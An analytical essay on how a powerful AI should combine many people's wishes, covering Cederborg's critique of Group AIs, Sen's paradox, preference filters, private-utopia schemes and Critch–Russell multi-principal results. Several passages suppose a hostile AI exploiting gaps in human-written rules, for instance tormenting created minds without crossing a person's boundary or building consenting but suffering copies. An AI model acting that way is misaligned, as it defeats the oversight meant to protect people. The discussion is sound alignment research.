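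Some researchers hope to protect people without deciding whose wishes count. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a LessWrong post, suggests defining much of an agent's safety as the preservation of its *membrane*, the boundary between it and the world. A bacterium survives only while its membrane is intact, and a human mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. The post quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. An AI could then respect Steve's boundary without knowing what he wants, and Dave's neighbours would have no say over what happens inside Dave's boundary.

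It is hard to say what counts as crossing such a boundary. A commenter on the post asked whether it would include distracting someone by speaking, or destroying all their food without touching their body.

Cederborg's objection, in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, applies even to a very strict boundary. Suppose the AI never affects what Steve does or experiences, and never obtains information from inside his membrane. It could still create minds that he would care about and torment them without telling him. Someone who knew Steve before the AI existed could tell it which minds to create.

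Designers could close that gap, but an AI that wanted to hurt Steve would look for other gaps, including some that no human could think of. Making the AI want to respect the membrane wouldn't help if it could hurt him without crossing it. Cederborg concludes that Steve's membrane has to cover the moment when the AI adopts preferences about him, which amounts to giving him self-referring influence.

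This is a good argument against relying on boundaries to contain a hostile AI, and it supports the premise that a powerful AI will get what it wants for Steve. It doesn't show that an AI serving humanity would be hostile.

### Whether goodwill could be enough

Cederborg goes too far in saying that, without self-referring influence, Steve has no reason to expect a Group AI to want to help him rather than hurt him. The AI's wishes come from people, and if most people wish strangers well, many aggregation rules will produce an AI that does too. Similarly, most parents want good things for their newborn baby, even though the baby has no say over what they want.

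Cederborg has two replies. The first is that some rules magnify the wishes of a hostile few, as when a cruel 1% dominates the parliament. The second is that nobody noticed this problem for years, so the lack of a known flaw in a future proposal would be poor evidence that it was safe. Both are good reasons for caution, but they show only that Steve can't be sure how the AI will treat him, which falls short of Cederborg's claim that the AI would be bad for him in expectation.

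Whether uncertainty is enough reason for Steve to refuse depends on the stakes. If a hostile AI would be 1,000 times as bad for him as a friendly one would be good, he should refuse the gamble when the chance of hostility is above 1 in 1,001, so general goodwill would have to keep the chance below that for him to accept. If a hostile AI would be only as bad as a friendly one would be good, he should accept at any chance of hostility below one half. Cederborg's premise therefore depends partly on how bad an outcome a superintelligence could create, which is the same unsettled question the parliament depended on.

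Goodwill also does little to protect Steve from people who want to improve him. His mother may want him to stop smoking, and a missionary may sincerely want to save his soul. Dave's neighbours aren't cruel either. Kind people are unlikely to torture anyone, but their kindness might make them more likely to interfere in this way.

Self-referring influence would not remove every danger. For example, it would not protect Steve from the man who wants exactly one world, because that man may have no wishes about Steve that Steve could reject.

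Designers could instead rely on one person's goodwill by extrapolating someone decent, Tim, and letting him choose the rule for combining everyone's wishes. Cederborg objects that there is no correct rule for Tim to discover, so if the extrapolation went slightly wrong, being clever would not lead him back to the right answer. That is true, but Tim could still look at what each rule would do to people and reject the ones that hurt them, in which case Steve's safety would depend on Tim's character.

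A commenter on Cederborg's membrane post would give up on satisfying everyone and settle for the "loosest, smallest libertarian world government that prevents catastrophe". Steve might tolerate an AI with such a narrow job even if he had no say over its goals. But Cederborg's argument doesn't cover such an AI, because it concerns AIs with no restrictions on what they may do to Steve.

### Two readers and one book

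In the discussion below his 2025 post, Cederborg pointed a commenter to a much older result about people's wishes for each other. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) argued that some choices should be yours even if most people would prefer you to choose differently. His examples include the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which a "nosey" majority might want to decide for you. What Dave does with his knuckles is clearly another choice of this kind.

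Sen's proof uses a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. At most one of them will read the book.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it more. Prude would rather suffer through it than let Lewd have it. These preferences make it hard to rank the outcomes for the two of them as a group.

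1. Whether Lewd reads is Lewd's business, and he would rather read it than have nobody read it. So "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads is Prude's business, and he would rather not. So "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". So "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking is circular, so every outcome loses to some other. Sen proved more generally that no rule for group choice can accept every possible set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and also let at least two people each settle at least one choice between two options.

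Dave's case is simpler than Sen's because only one person's private life is at stake, and he disagrees with everyone else. His say over his own life conflicts with the wishes of a huge majority, which won't surprise anyone who believes in personal liberty. In Sen's case, liberty conflicts with unanimous agreement. An AI that acts only on wishes everyone shares would leave Dave alone, but even that AI can't always respect both Lewd's and Prude's choices about their own reading.

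Sen's theorem therefore supports Cederborg's incompatibility claim better than the knuckles example does. It requires us to accept that a Group AI should choose what every member prefers, but not that a majority of 8 billion to one defines what a group wants. The theorem also counts against his alternative, because an AI that always lets people decide about themselves will sometimes choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another it could have chosen.

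Pettit's republican account of freedom requires, roughly, that a person's liberty not depend on other people's goodwill, so someone with a kind master is still unfree. List (2004) sketched a formal version of this requirement in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* and found that it too is vulnerable to a form of Sen's paradox.

### Gibbard's waiver and Nozick's fence

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), showed that people's rights can conflict with each other even when no wish is unanimous. Suppose two neighbours each choose white or yellow for their own walls. One wants their walls to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever colours they have, one of them will want to repaint and will have the right to do so.

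Gibbard's remedy was to let people waive a right when using it would backfire. Prude has a right not to read the book. But if he uses it, Lewd will use his own right to read it, and Prude will get his last choice instead of his second. So Prude waives his right and reads the book himself. Lewd has no reason to waive his, because using it can't leave him worse off than if nobody read the book. This breaks the circle, and both prefer the outcome to Lewd reading the book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes an account in which the two agree on this outcome, which Sen considered illiberal.

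Gibbard's rule would leave Dave alone. Keeping his habit doesn't lead to anything he would like less than losing it, so he has no reason to waive his right. The rule accepts any set of preferences and never overrides a unanimous preference. It may be the nearest thing to a Group AI that lets people decide about themselves, although Cederborg's test would exclude it for refusing everyone else's wish about Dave. It also shows that people must be able to give up their right to decide.

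The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes for society. In his view, each person uses their rights to fix some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Once Lewd decides to read and Prude decides not to, society has nothing left to choose. Both would have preferred Prude to read instead of Lewd, but it is up to them whether to arrange that by contract.

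Nozick's approach suits an AI quite well. Its designers would set aside each person's own affairs before the AI started combining people's wishes, and the AI would serve the group in everything else. They would have to accept that the result is sometimes worse for everybody unless people make deals. They would also have to decide what counts as a person's own affairs, a question Nozick could leave to a theory of property and consent that many people reject.

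### Ignoring some wishes

Cederborg proposed a different fix in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He kept the parliament but added a filter. The AI ignores a preference about a person unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The filter works well on Yudkowsky's example of a cruel 1%. Their wish to create hell for everyone else no longer counts, so if the imagined lottery picks one of them, the worst they will do is keep all the resources, which is worth 0 to ordinary people. Without a deal, ordinary delegates expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, so they will refuse any deal that leaves them less than 99% of heaven. The most the cruel can demand falls from everything to 1%, their share of the population.

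It also deals sensibly with Lewd and Prude. If neither approves of the other's wishes about him, the AI ignores those wishes and Lewd reads the book. But both would do better by approving, because the AI can then count their shared preference for Prude to read it. Approval here serves the same purpose as Gibbard's waiver or Nozick's contract.

Filtering wishes is an old idea in moral philosophy. Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities but wanted to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that we count other people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished *personal preferences*, about what you will have or enjoy, from *external preferences*, about what other people will have. He objected to counting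 external preferences, even kind ones, because then how well someone fares depends on how much others like or respect them. For example, if non-swimmers vote for a pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers in effect get extra votes.

The three filters disagree about ordinary cases:

| Wish | Cederborg | Harsanyi | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fanatic wants Steve to suffer out of hatred | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
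| The neighbours, without malice, want Dave to stop liking to crack his knuckles | Ignored | Counted | Ignored |
| Steve's mother wants him to stop smoking for his health, and he objects | Counted | Counted | Ignored |
| A friend wants Steve to have a bigger house, and he approves | Counted | Counted | Ignored |

The commenter who debated Pareto improvements with Cederborg had in mind a filter close to Harsanyi's, under which people may prefer that Dave stop cracking his knuckles but may not prefer that he suffer. Cederborg replied with the example of George, who wants heretics to undergo a particular treatment because he thinks it would be rather nice if the universe were arranged that way. George might want each heretic put in whatever situation would make George feel the most regret. This wish doesn't mention suffering, so a ban on wishes for suffering wouldn't exclude it. Cederborg doubts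 that anyone could list every kind of dangerous wish in advance. His own filter has the advantage of not needing a list of bad motives, but applying it requires determining which wishes are about Steve and which express concern for him.

### Which wishes are about Steve

One test is whether a wish refers to Steve, directly or as one of a group such as heretics. A wish can easily pass that test by accident. The Bob who would rather have no AI than one that spares Dave objects to an unethical AI running the world, so his wish refers to an AI and not to Dave. Cederborg used people like Bob to attack the commenter's filter, but they are also a problem for his own, because Dave is in danger again if the wish gets through.

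If a wish is about Dave whenever granting it would affect him, then Bob's wish is about Dave, but so is almost every other wish. A new railway, a ban on Sunday shopping and a change in the price of wheat would all affect Dave, so he could block other people's wishes about any of them. With billions of people holding such vetoes, the AI could do as little as when it was limited to Pareto improvements.

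The filter is simple only when the value someone places on Steve's life can be separated from the value they place on everything else. This may not be possible even for a wish that plainly involves Steve. Suppose Ana is thinking of giving a party. She values it at 10 if Steve comes and at 0 if he stays away, and values a quiet evening at 3. If the AI deletes her preference about whether Steve comes, it still has to know whether she wants the party, and that depends on whether it assumes he will come. The AI could ask Steve first, but his answer may depend on what Ana does, as with the neighbours and their walls.

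People may also disagree about what an event is. Lewd sees reading a novel as a private pleasure, but Prude may see it as an assault on public morals. Individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences even when a theory allows for such differences, according to a result by the philosopher Hun Chung described on the science site Mapping Ignorance. Some had hoped this allowance would soften Sen's paradox.

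A more serious gap is that the filter protects only the people the AI takes its goal from. If the cruel 1% want the AI to create new minds and torment them, no existing person can withhold approval, because the wish isn't about anyone alive. Ordinary people would still be horrified, and if they valued that outcome at −100, the cruel would regain all the bargaining power the filter took from them. Cederborg could extend the protection to any mind the AI might create, but such minds can't approve or refuse in advance, so somebody would have to decide on their behalf.

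### Who judges what is good for Steve

The exception for well-being allows wishes that Steve objects to. In a slight variant of the knuckle case, everyone wants Dave to lose the habit because they think he would be happier if he fitted in, and they may be right. Their wish now counts as concern for his well-being, so the filter allows the AI to change him against his will. But according to Cederborg's proof, an AI that changes Dave without his control clearly lacks the SPADI feature. By that standard, an AI with this filter lacks it too, unless the designers define well-being in a way that rules out such changes.

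They could let the group decide what is good for Dave, but that would again leave him subject to the group's judgment. They could adopt a fixed theory of well-being, such as the view that it consists of pleasure, but then anyone who values something else more, such as a hard religious life, would have no protection from people who wanted to make them comfortable. They could ask an extrapolated Dave, who might know better than Dave does, but if extrapolation has changed him a great deal, Dave may feel that a stranger is consenting for him.

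Or they could ask Dave as he is now. Concern for his well-being would then count only when he agreed that that's what it was, so the exception would add little to his approval. This version best fits Cederborg's argument. It would let Steve go on smoking, and his mother could talk to him about it but couldn't enlist the AI. It's also unclear what would be left for the group to decide if the AI took each person's word about their own life.

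## AIs that each serve one person

When an AI serves only Steve, it is clear who decides about him, because the only wishes about Steve that it acts on are his own. It needs no aggregation rule, and Steve can tell it if it misreads him. Nobody has to work out which of Ana's wishes are about Steve, because the AI doesn't act on hers.

### One owner

An AI that serves only Steve suits him and may be terrible for everyone else. Ana's wishes affect what his AI does only if Steve cares about her or needs something from her, and the owner of a powerful enough AI needs nothing from anyone. Steve's AI would have direct alignment and perhaps no social alignment. Ana also has no say in the preferences it adopts about her. A Group AI would give her one vote in 8 billion, which is hardly better, so Cederborg's argument should lead her to oppose Steve's AI as firmly as a Group AI. Cederborg doesn't deny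 this. He thinks most people can already see that doing what one person wants may be bad for others, and he writes about groups because the danger there is easier to miss.

Ana's main protection is Steve's character. If a lottery picked the AI's owner from everyone alive, the random-dictator baseline would become real. With Yudkowsky's cruel 1%, an ordinary person could expect 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. That figure assumes the other 99% would share heaven with everyone else. If half of them kept everything for themselves and left other people with 0, it would fall to 0.495 − 1 = −0.505.

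Parliamentarian CEV is one of Cederborg's worst examples of a Group AI, but if every delegate accepts a deal, each must expect it to be at least as good as the lottery. Ordinary people would therefore do at least as well, on average, under Parliamentarian CEV as under an AI belonging to a random stranger.

A carefully chosen owner would be safer. On the same numbers, other people should accept the gamble if the chance of a cruel owner is below 1 in 101, provided that an owner who isn't cruel would be generous. But the first owner will probably be whoever builds the AI or seizes it, and neither route favours kind people. Designers could also forbid the AI to harm anyone on its owner's orders, but they would have to define harm, and an AI trying to hurt Ana for Steve would look for gaps in the definition.

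### A universe each

Giving everyone an AI of their own would remove the owner's advantage. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem of aligning an AI with many people into three parts: learning what each person values, combining the results, and building a system that acts on the combination. He thinks combining people's values is the hardest part, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests. He therefore proposes skipping it by giving each person an *individual simulated universe*, a virtual world that a superintelligent AI keeps adjusting to that person's extrapolated volition.

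People could enter their simulated universes as software copies of themselves, or stay in their bodies while robots looked after them. Someone could be a king, a slave or a villain. A villain would hurt nobody if the other inhabitants were characters with no inner life, and people could undo anything they regretted. Two people could share a universe if they agreed on values, though it would suit each of them less well, and Yampolskiy wants them to have the option of a "divorce". If an AI failed, it would ruin one simulated universe without affecting the rest of humanity. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such worlds.

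Many of the conflicts that a Group AI faces would disappear. Dave could crack his knuckles in his universe while his neighbours enjoyed the company of a simulated Dave who had given it up. Intef and Ahmose could each have a temple, but Intef wants the original stones, and his would be simulated. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget that they are in a simulation, since constant awareness of it might be bad for them. Intef would then believe that he had what he wanted. Yampolskiy leaves for further study whether this would satisfy Intef's wish or only hide from him that it had not been met.

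He claims that the scheme is strictly better for all possible agents except those who value other people's worlds being less well aligned. That exception covers fanatics who want heretics to suffer, but not someone like Steve's mother, who may want to live with her real son when he would rather live alone. She does not want to spoil his universe, but a simulated son would not satisfy her.

Yampolskiy accepts that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes, or the physical computers that run them all. A superintelligence would have to act as an "operating system" for the physical world, dividing resources among the universes. He advises against letting the universes compete, because even that AI might be unable to settle a fight between superintelligent agents. So everyone would still depend on one AI, and Yampolskiy doesn't explain how it would acquire its goal.

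### Private worlds as the least we should accept

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks any reasonable way of combining people's values should do at least as well as an AI that builds a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wants. Groups who agree could share a utopia. Nobody could simulate an existing person without their consent, but people could fill their utopias with newly created underlings to dominate. Kosoy concedes that this may be bad, but still much prefers it to an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

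In Kosoy's account, the private worlds result from a bargain among everyone alive when the AI starts. She assumes that everyone dies if they fail to agree, which she thinks is natural if the alternative is a misaligned AI. The Nash solution could then be harsh on someone notorious whom millions of people want to hurt, because that person would accept anything better than death. She expects better results from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

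She also suggested a way to stop people from bargaining over each other's lives. Let *x*ᵢ stand for everything person *i* experiences, *x*₋ᵢ for everyone else's experiences, and *y* for whatever nobody observes directly. Kosoy replaces the person's utility function *u* with a "denosed" version *Du*:

*Du*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = the maximum of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*) over every possible *x*′

The new function rates each outcome as though other people were already living exactly as person *i* would like. The bargaining then has two rounds.

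1. Everyone bargains using the denosed functions, with death as the result of failure. This produces a provisional outcome.
2. Everyone bargains again using their real utility functions, and the provisional outcome stands unless they agree on something better.

Suppose that Steve and Ana have ten units of resources to divide. Steve's utility equals his share, Ana's equals her share minus half of his, and both value death at 0. Ordinary Nash bargaining maximises (10 − 1.5*s*) × *s*, where *s* is Steve's share, so Ana's spite raises her share to 6⅔ units and leaves Steve with 3⅓. With denosed functions, the AI maximises (10 − *s*) × *s* and each gets five. In the second round Ana can gain only if Steve loses, so the equal division stands. If each had something in their world that they hardly cared about and the other hated, they could agree to remove both.

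The method removes Ana's wishes about Steve's experiences but not her wishes about her own, and she might want to watch a perfect simulation of Steve suffering. Another commenter pointed out that her experience might then contain a copy of Steve in pain, and that Steve could stop this in the second round only by offering her something she liked better. Kosoy hoped that a more rigorous theory would let the AI treat almost any scene as satisfying Ana's wish, but she wasn't sure it would work.

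People would also have reasons to lie about what they want. Kosoy proposed giving each person an AI lawyer to bargain for them, so that a skilled liar would have no advantage. The lawyers might still lie to each other, for example by claiming that a tolerable outcome was worse than death. If too many did this, they could rule out every agreement. Kosoy accepted that the solution was "not very satisfactory".

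### ELYSIUM

*The ELYSIUM Proposal*, by the LessWrong user Roko (2024), describes a more detailed scheme in which each person has an *Advocate*, an AI that represents their extrapolated volition and builds a utopia for them. People can pool their resources to live together. Baseline rules apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using utopias as weapons. An Advocate may create new minds only if those minds would enthusiastically consent to being created.

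Another user invited Cederborg to criticise the proposal, and Roko added two mechanisms during the argument that followed. One is the *cosmic block*, which lets a person stop other utopias from knowing anything about them beyond the results of a few set tests, such as whether torture is taking place. The other lets people stop things they hate by giving up resources. If Ana's world spends resources on a computation, Steve can stop it by giving up an equal amount of his own, and the system destroys both amounts. Roko wanted people who couldn't bear something in another world to have an alternative to attacking the whole system. Because both sides would lose resources, he expected them to negotiate first.

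### A copy that consents

Cederborg assumed that the system would enforce every rule perfectly and that each Advocate would represent its client without error. He then returned to the Bob who thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics and wants such an AI to build his utopia. Bob would prefer a world without heretics, but Steve is one, so Bob's Advocate sets out to punish him.

The Advocate designs a mind that Cederborg calls OldSteve, which is what Steve would become if he went through a particular set of events. OldSteve thinks he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to being created. He suffers horribly because of how his mind works. Nobody is torturing him, so the Advocate has broken no rule. Steve considers OldSteve a version of himself and would be horrified. The Advocate can make many such copies, each slightly different, and keep them alive for a very long time.

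Roko replied that this was a problem only if Advocates were far more capable than the AIs that checked for aggression. He thought isolation would reduce the need for policing, since most conflict happens between people who live close together and few people pursue vendettas on other continents. He was more worried that people would haggle over what rights they had in each other's utopias. He admitted he had no fully satisfactory answer.

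As a further protection, he suggested that the cosmic block should keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists, and remove Steve from Bob's memory. Cederborg thought this would damage everyone's minds. Deleting Steve from Bob's memory would also mean deleting every conversation Bob had about him. Two friends who once nearly fell out over Steve would no longer know why. The Advocates would then have to extrapolate people with many gaps in their memories. The Advocates also couldn't help write the rules for deletion, because they couldn't be created until the deletion was finished. Bob's Advocate would still be looking for heretics, and it might find Steve through his effects on other people or through negotiations about who should share a world.

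Roko conceded that even if Bob forgot Steve, his Advocate might invent a similar person, "OldEve", and mistreat her instead. He wanted created minds to be taught honestly how the system works and given a chance to leave, and he suggested checking how much of their existence was miserable. He didn't want a complete ban on creating people with limited lives, because many of them might be glad to exist. Cederborg pointed out that education wouldn't help OldSteve, who isn't missing any information, though a limit on misery probably would.

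Cederborg is right that perfect enforcement doesn't fix a faulty rule. He also claims, as he does about membranes, that no set of human patches would hold against a cleverer AI. Roko's point about relative power is a better answer to that claim, because AIs as capable as the Advocate could write the rules and revise them when somebody found a gap. But they would need a broader aim than enforcing a list, such as protecting each person from harm by that person's own standard. That would mean overruling Bob, who thinks it is wrong for an AI to protect heretics.

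Cederborg's own remedy is self-referring influence, which would keep Bob's Advocate from ever acquiring the wish to punish Steve. Roko expected more conflict over a single AI's wishes than over separate places that each person controls. This objection is fair if everyone has to influence the same AI, but Bob's Advocate could drop Bob's wishes about Steve without changing the rest of Bob's utopia.

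### Burning what you don't need

The payment mechanism is easier to attack, because it favours people who need very little. Suppose everyone starts with one share of resources, and ten people can live comfortably on a tenth of a share each. Together they can burn nine shares to stop everything in nine other people's worlds, which kills those people. They can also threaten to do this to anyone who won't change the way they live. They burn no shares when a victim gives in, so they can keep making threats until nine people have refused and been killed.

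A majority can overpower everyone else even if each person has their own AI. Cederborg imagines that 55% of people use up 45% of all resources to destroy the 45% that belongs to the minority. The majority can then use the remaining 10% to hurt the people it has disenfranchised. More generally, a majority with a share *m* of the resources has 2*m* − 1 left afterwards, so a majority of 51% would have 2% left. After an AI has reorganised the world, 2% might still be far more than anybody needs. The same 51% could also dominate an AI that followed majority votes.

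Roko answered that if ELYSIUM forbade this, a majority willing to give up so much would stop anyone from building it. Cederborg thought this confused people today with their future Advocates. Today's majority is disorganised, and blocking the project would be risky. Once the AIs exist, the same people could hurt the minority with resources they don't want, so they might do it even if they hardly cared.

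Roko also wanted to ban threats, as most countries ban protection rackets. That would help against people who threaten others for profit and would rather not follow through. Cederborg's majority would be content to carry out the threat, so if they couldn't threaten, they might burn the resources anyway. The killings would stop if the mechanism couldn't touch the resources each person needs to stay alive. But some people would then be unable to stop what they most hated, and they would again have a reason to attack the whole system.

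### Who makes the rules between worlds

Each proposal gives people control inside their own world and leaves some questions for everybody together.

| Proposal | What the shared rules have to settle | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual simulated universes | How to divide resources and stop sabotage | An AI whose goal Yampolskiy doesn't specify |
| Private utopias | What each person gets, and whether private worlds are the best arrangement | A bargain among everyone alive at the start |
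| ELYSIUM | What counts as torture and consent, who may know about whom, and what people may destroy | Possibly a negotiation at the start, with help from AIs |

If everyone's wishes determine these rules, the AI that enforces them is a Group AI with a limited job. It needs an aggregation rule, and the bargaining advantages that were a problem for Parliamentarian CEV could recur when people negotiate over what counts as torture. Kosoy's scheme is a Group AI from the outset, since private worlds are just what she hopes the group will choose. If the designers write the rules themselves, the group makes no decision, but Steve still has no say.

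A commenter on ELYSIUM thought that bargaining might be unnecessary, because an aligned superintelligence could just give everyone an equal share of computing power. That would be simple and probably popular, but somebody would still have to decide who gets a share. If every mind gets one, a person could make a billion copies of himself and collect a billion shares. If only people alive at the start get one, as in Kosoy's scheme, children born later would depend on their parents' goodwill.

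A shared AI with a limited job is still less dangerous than the unrestricted Group AIs that Cederborg criticises. Its rules might ban sabotage without regulating a person's religion. But the limits would have to hold. If 8 billion people could change them by majority vote, they could ban that person's religion in every world at once.

Individual-serving AIs also endanger Steve. Each Advocate takes its wishes about him from its client, and he has no more influence over those wishes than he would have over a Group AI's. He is safer in one way, because a hostile Advocate has only its client's resources, while a hostile Group AI would have everything. But he needs the rules to restrain every Advocate that wants to hurt him. The lack of self-referring influence is therefore a fault of powerful AIs in both classes, although Cederborg presents it as the underlying problem with Group AIs.

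### An AI that follows instructions

Everything so far assumes that someone builds a sovereign AI. In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Seth Herd thought that Cederborg was analysing the wrong targets. He expected that the first AIs with general, human-level ability would instead follow instructions, partly because such AIs are easier to build than ones that share humanity's values. He also expected that anyone about to switch on an AI that might improve itself would prefer one that accepts correction.

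If such an AI takes instructions from one person, it belongs with the AIs that serve individuals. If Herd is right, Steve should first ask who gives the instructions. Herd fears that a "vicious human" might get control and keep it forever.

Cederborg replied that such an AI might be a step towards a Group AI, and also argued that its builders might not decide what comes next. A coalition of governments strong enough to stop rival AI projects might also be strong enough to choose a sovereign AI, and it would be easy for them to defend choosing one that claims to serve all of humanity.

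They might also have to choose in a hurry. Cederborg imagines that the United Nations Security Council controls an instruction-following AI and has used it to shut down every rival. The five permanent members agree on a sovereign AI but want more time to look for hidden flaws. Then a new political movement comes close to winning power in one of the five countries. If it wins, it could veto the launch, so the present governments may lose their chance unless they launch now. Shutting down every rival has given them very little extra time. Herd thought a pause in AI development too unlikely to be worth discussing, but the example needs only an AI that can stop its rivals.

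The governments could ask the instruction-following AI which Group AI to build. Cederborg objects that there is no correct answer until someone has decided what would make an answer correct. He compares the instruction-following AI to an AI built to make paperclips, which won't discover that paperclips are the wrong goal however clever it gets. An AI adviser might talk people into Parliamentarian CEV without recognising that anything was wrong with it.

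This seems too pessimistic about advice. Anyone can understand the fault in Parliamentarian CEV, which is that a cruel 1% may end up with everything. An adviser that could work this out and describe it accurately wouldn't need to know that it was bad, because the people listening would know. Cederborg answers that the AI's idea of a good explanation might work well on other subjects and fail on this one. He accepts that an adviser might help a great deal, and claims only that nobody can count on it.

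### Asking one person to choose the rule

Designers could also let the extrapolated self of Tim, the decent person, choose the aggregation rule for everyone. The AI would serve an individual at first, since only Tim's wishes would count, and would become a Group AI when his choice took effect. Tim would then be one of 8 billion people, and a rule that worked badly could hurt him as easily as it could hurt Steve.

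In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg points out that Parliamentarian CEV would be a valid answer to the question Tim has to settle, because it defines a group will. The designers couldn't catch a bad extrapolation by comparing extrapolated Tim's choice with an ideal Tim's, because they have already defined the ideal Tim as whatever their extrapolation produces. They could also ask him to define an AI that gives everyone self-referring influence. Appointing Tim therefore doesn't settle whether to build a Group AI, and the designers have to decide that before they know what to ask him.

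If Tim can change the rule whenever he dislikes a result, he never hands over control, and the AI is his own. Another commenter argued more broadly that every way of combining people's wishes depends on somebody's values, so a designer who aligns an AI with society has really aligned it with a society made up of the designer. This goes too far. Choosing the rule gives Tim a great deal of power, but less than choosing the outcome, because if he chooses majority voting and loses the vote, the AI will do something he dislikes.

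### One person's AI under a collective name

Cederborg suggests using a proposer's response to criticism to tell whether a proposed Group AI is really meant to serve a group or is a disguised proposal for an AI that serves one person. Suppose Mike wants an AI that does whatever Mike wants, and somebody objects that it would hurt Steve. Mike might say that he is kind, or that he doesn't care. He wouldn't say that an AI that hurt Steve must, by definition, contain a mistake, because an AI can do exactly what Mike wants and still hurt Steve. Someone proposing a Group AI may well say that an AI that hurt people must, by definition, contain a mistake, since people find it natural to think that what humanity wants can't be bad for humans. Cederborg thinks this answer shows that the proposer really has a group in mind, but is also confused.

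He thinks loose labels help hide the confusion. Suppose someone uses "Gavagai" sometimes for Gregg and sometimes for Gregg's cells. "Seat belts are good for Gavagai" is true in both senses, so a listener may not notice when the meaning changes. The speaker can then claim that doing what Gavagai wants could never be bad for Gavagai. The shifting meaning of "CEV" can mislead people in the same way.

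The test shows what an honest proposer has in mind. Cederborg assumes basic honesty and competence, so the test won't catch a would-be dictator who describes his own AI as the will of the people, since he would give the same answer as a sincere believer. Examining the AI's design would work better. One could hold one person's wishes fixed, vary everyone else's, and see whether the AI's plans change. If they never do, whatever that person wants, the AI serves that person alone, and he is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

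It matters that the test covers everything the person might have wanted. Under equal-variance scaling, if Bob will accept only one world, he gets that world however ordinary people feel about it, so he looks like a dictator. If he had ordinary wishes, he would have no more influence than anyone else. The AI is a Group AI by design, but as long as Bob will accept only that one world, Steve is in much the same position as if the AI served Bob alone.

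## One assistant with several owners who disagree

Researchers can't build an AI for 8 billion people to test how it behaves, but they have mathematical models of an assistant with a few owners. These models allow a direct test of Cederborg's claim that conclusions about an AI serving one person may not hold for one serving a group. Researchers can prove a result for an assistant with one owner, add a second owner who wants something different, and check whether the proof still holds.

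### Two owners as one

The best reason to expect it to work is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It has four conditions:

1. Each member of the group ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's own ranking also has this form.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If some members prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.
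4. Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with every weight above zero:

*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) apply this idea to an agent that acts for several principals. A *policy* is a complete plan for what the agent will do after anything it might observe. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it. When the principals share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

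A graph can show why. Each policy is a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The agent can toss a coin, fair or biased, to choose between any two policies, so it can also reach every point on the line between them. The reachable points therefore fill a shape with no dents, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights for Ana and Ben.

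A robot that maximises half of Ana's utility plus half of Ben's behaves exactly as it would for one owner with that combined utility function. Anything that holds for every robot with a single utility function also holds for theirs. If serving a group involved nothing more than this, a group would be just another principal, and a separate theory of Group AIs would have little to explain.

The theorem doesn't protect either owner, though. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a policy that maximises one owner's utility and ignores the other's is Pareto-optimal. Even with equal weights, the robot would let Ben lose 4 so that Ana could gain 5.

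### Betting on the rain

Real owners rarely agree about all the probabilities. Critch and Russell prove that when principals disagree about them, a Pareto-optimal agent must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent observes, which over time shifts weight towards the principals whose beliefs best predict those observations.

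Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, Ben thinks there is a 10% chance, and it rains.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to rain | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New weight, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ana and Ben's disagreement about the weather can matter even if neither cares about the weather itself. Suppose their robot will divide a cake tomorrow, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. (Critch and Russell use these numbers, but the owners in their example disagree about the cake's colour.) If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Ana the whole cake when it rains and Ben the whole cake when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because Ana is 90% sure it will rain and Ben is 90% sure it won't. Both prefer the second policy,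 which is in effect a bet on the weather.

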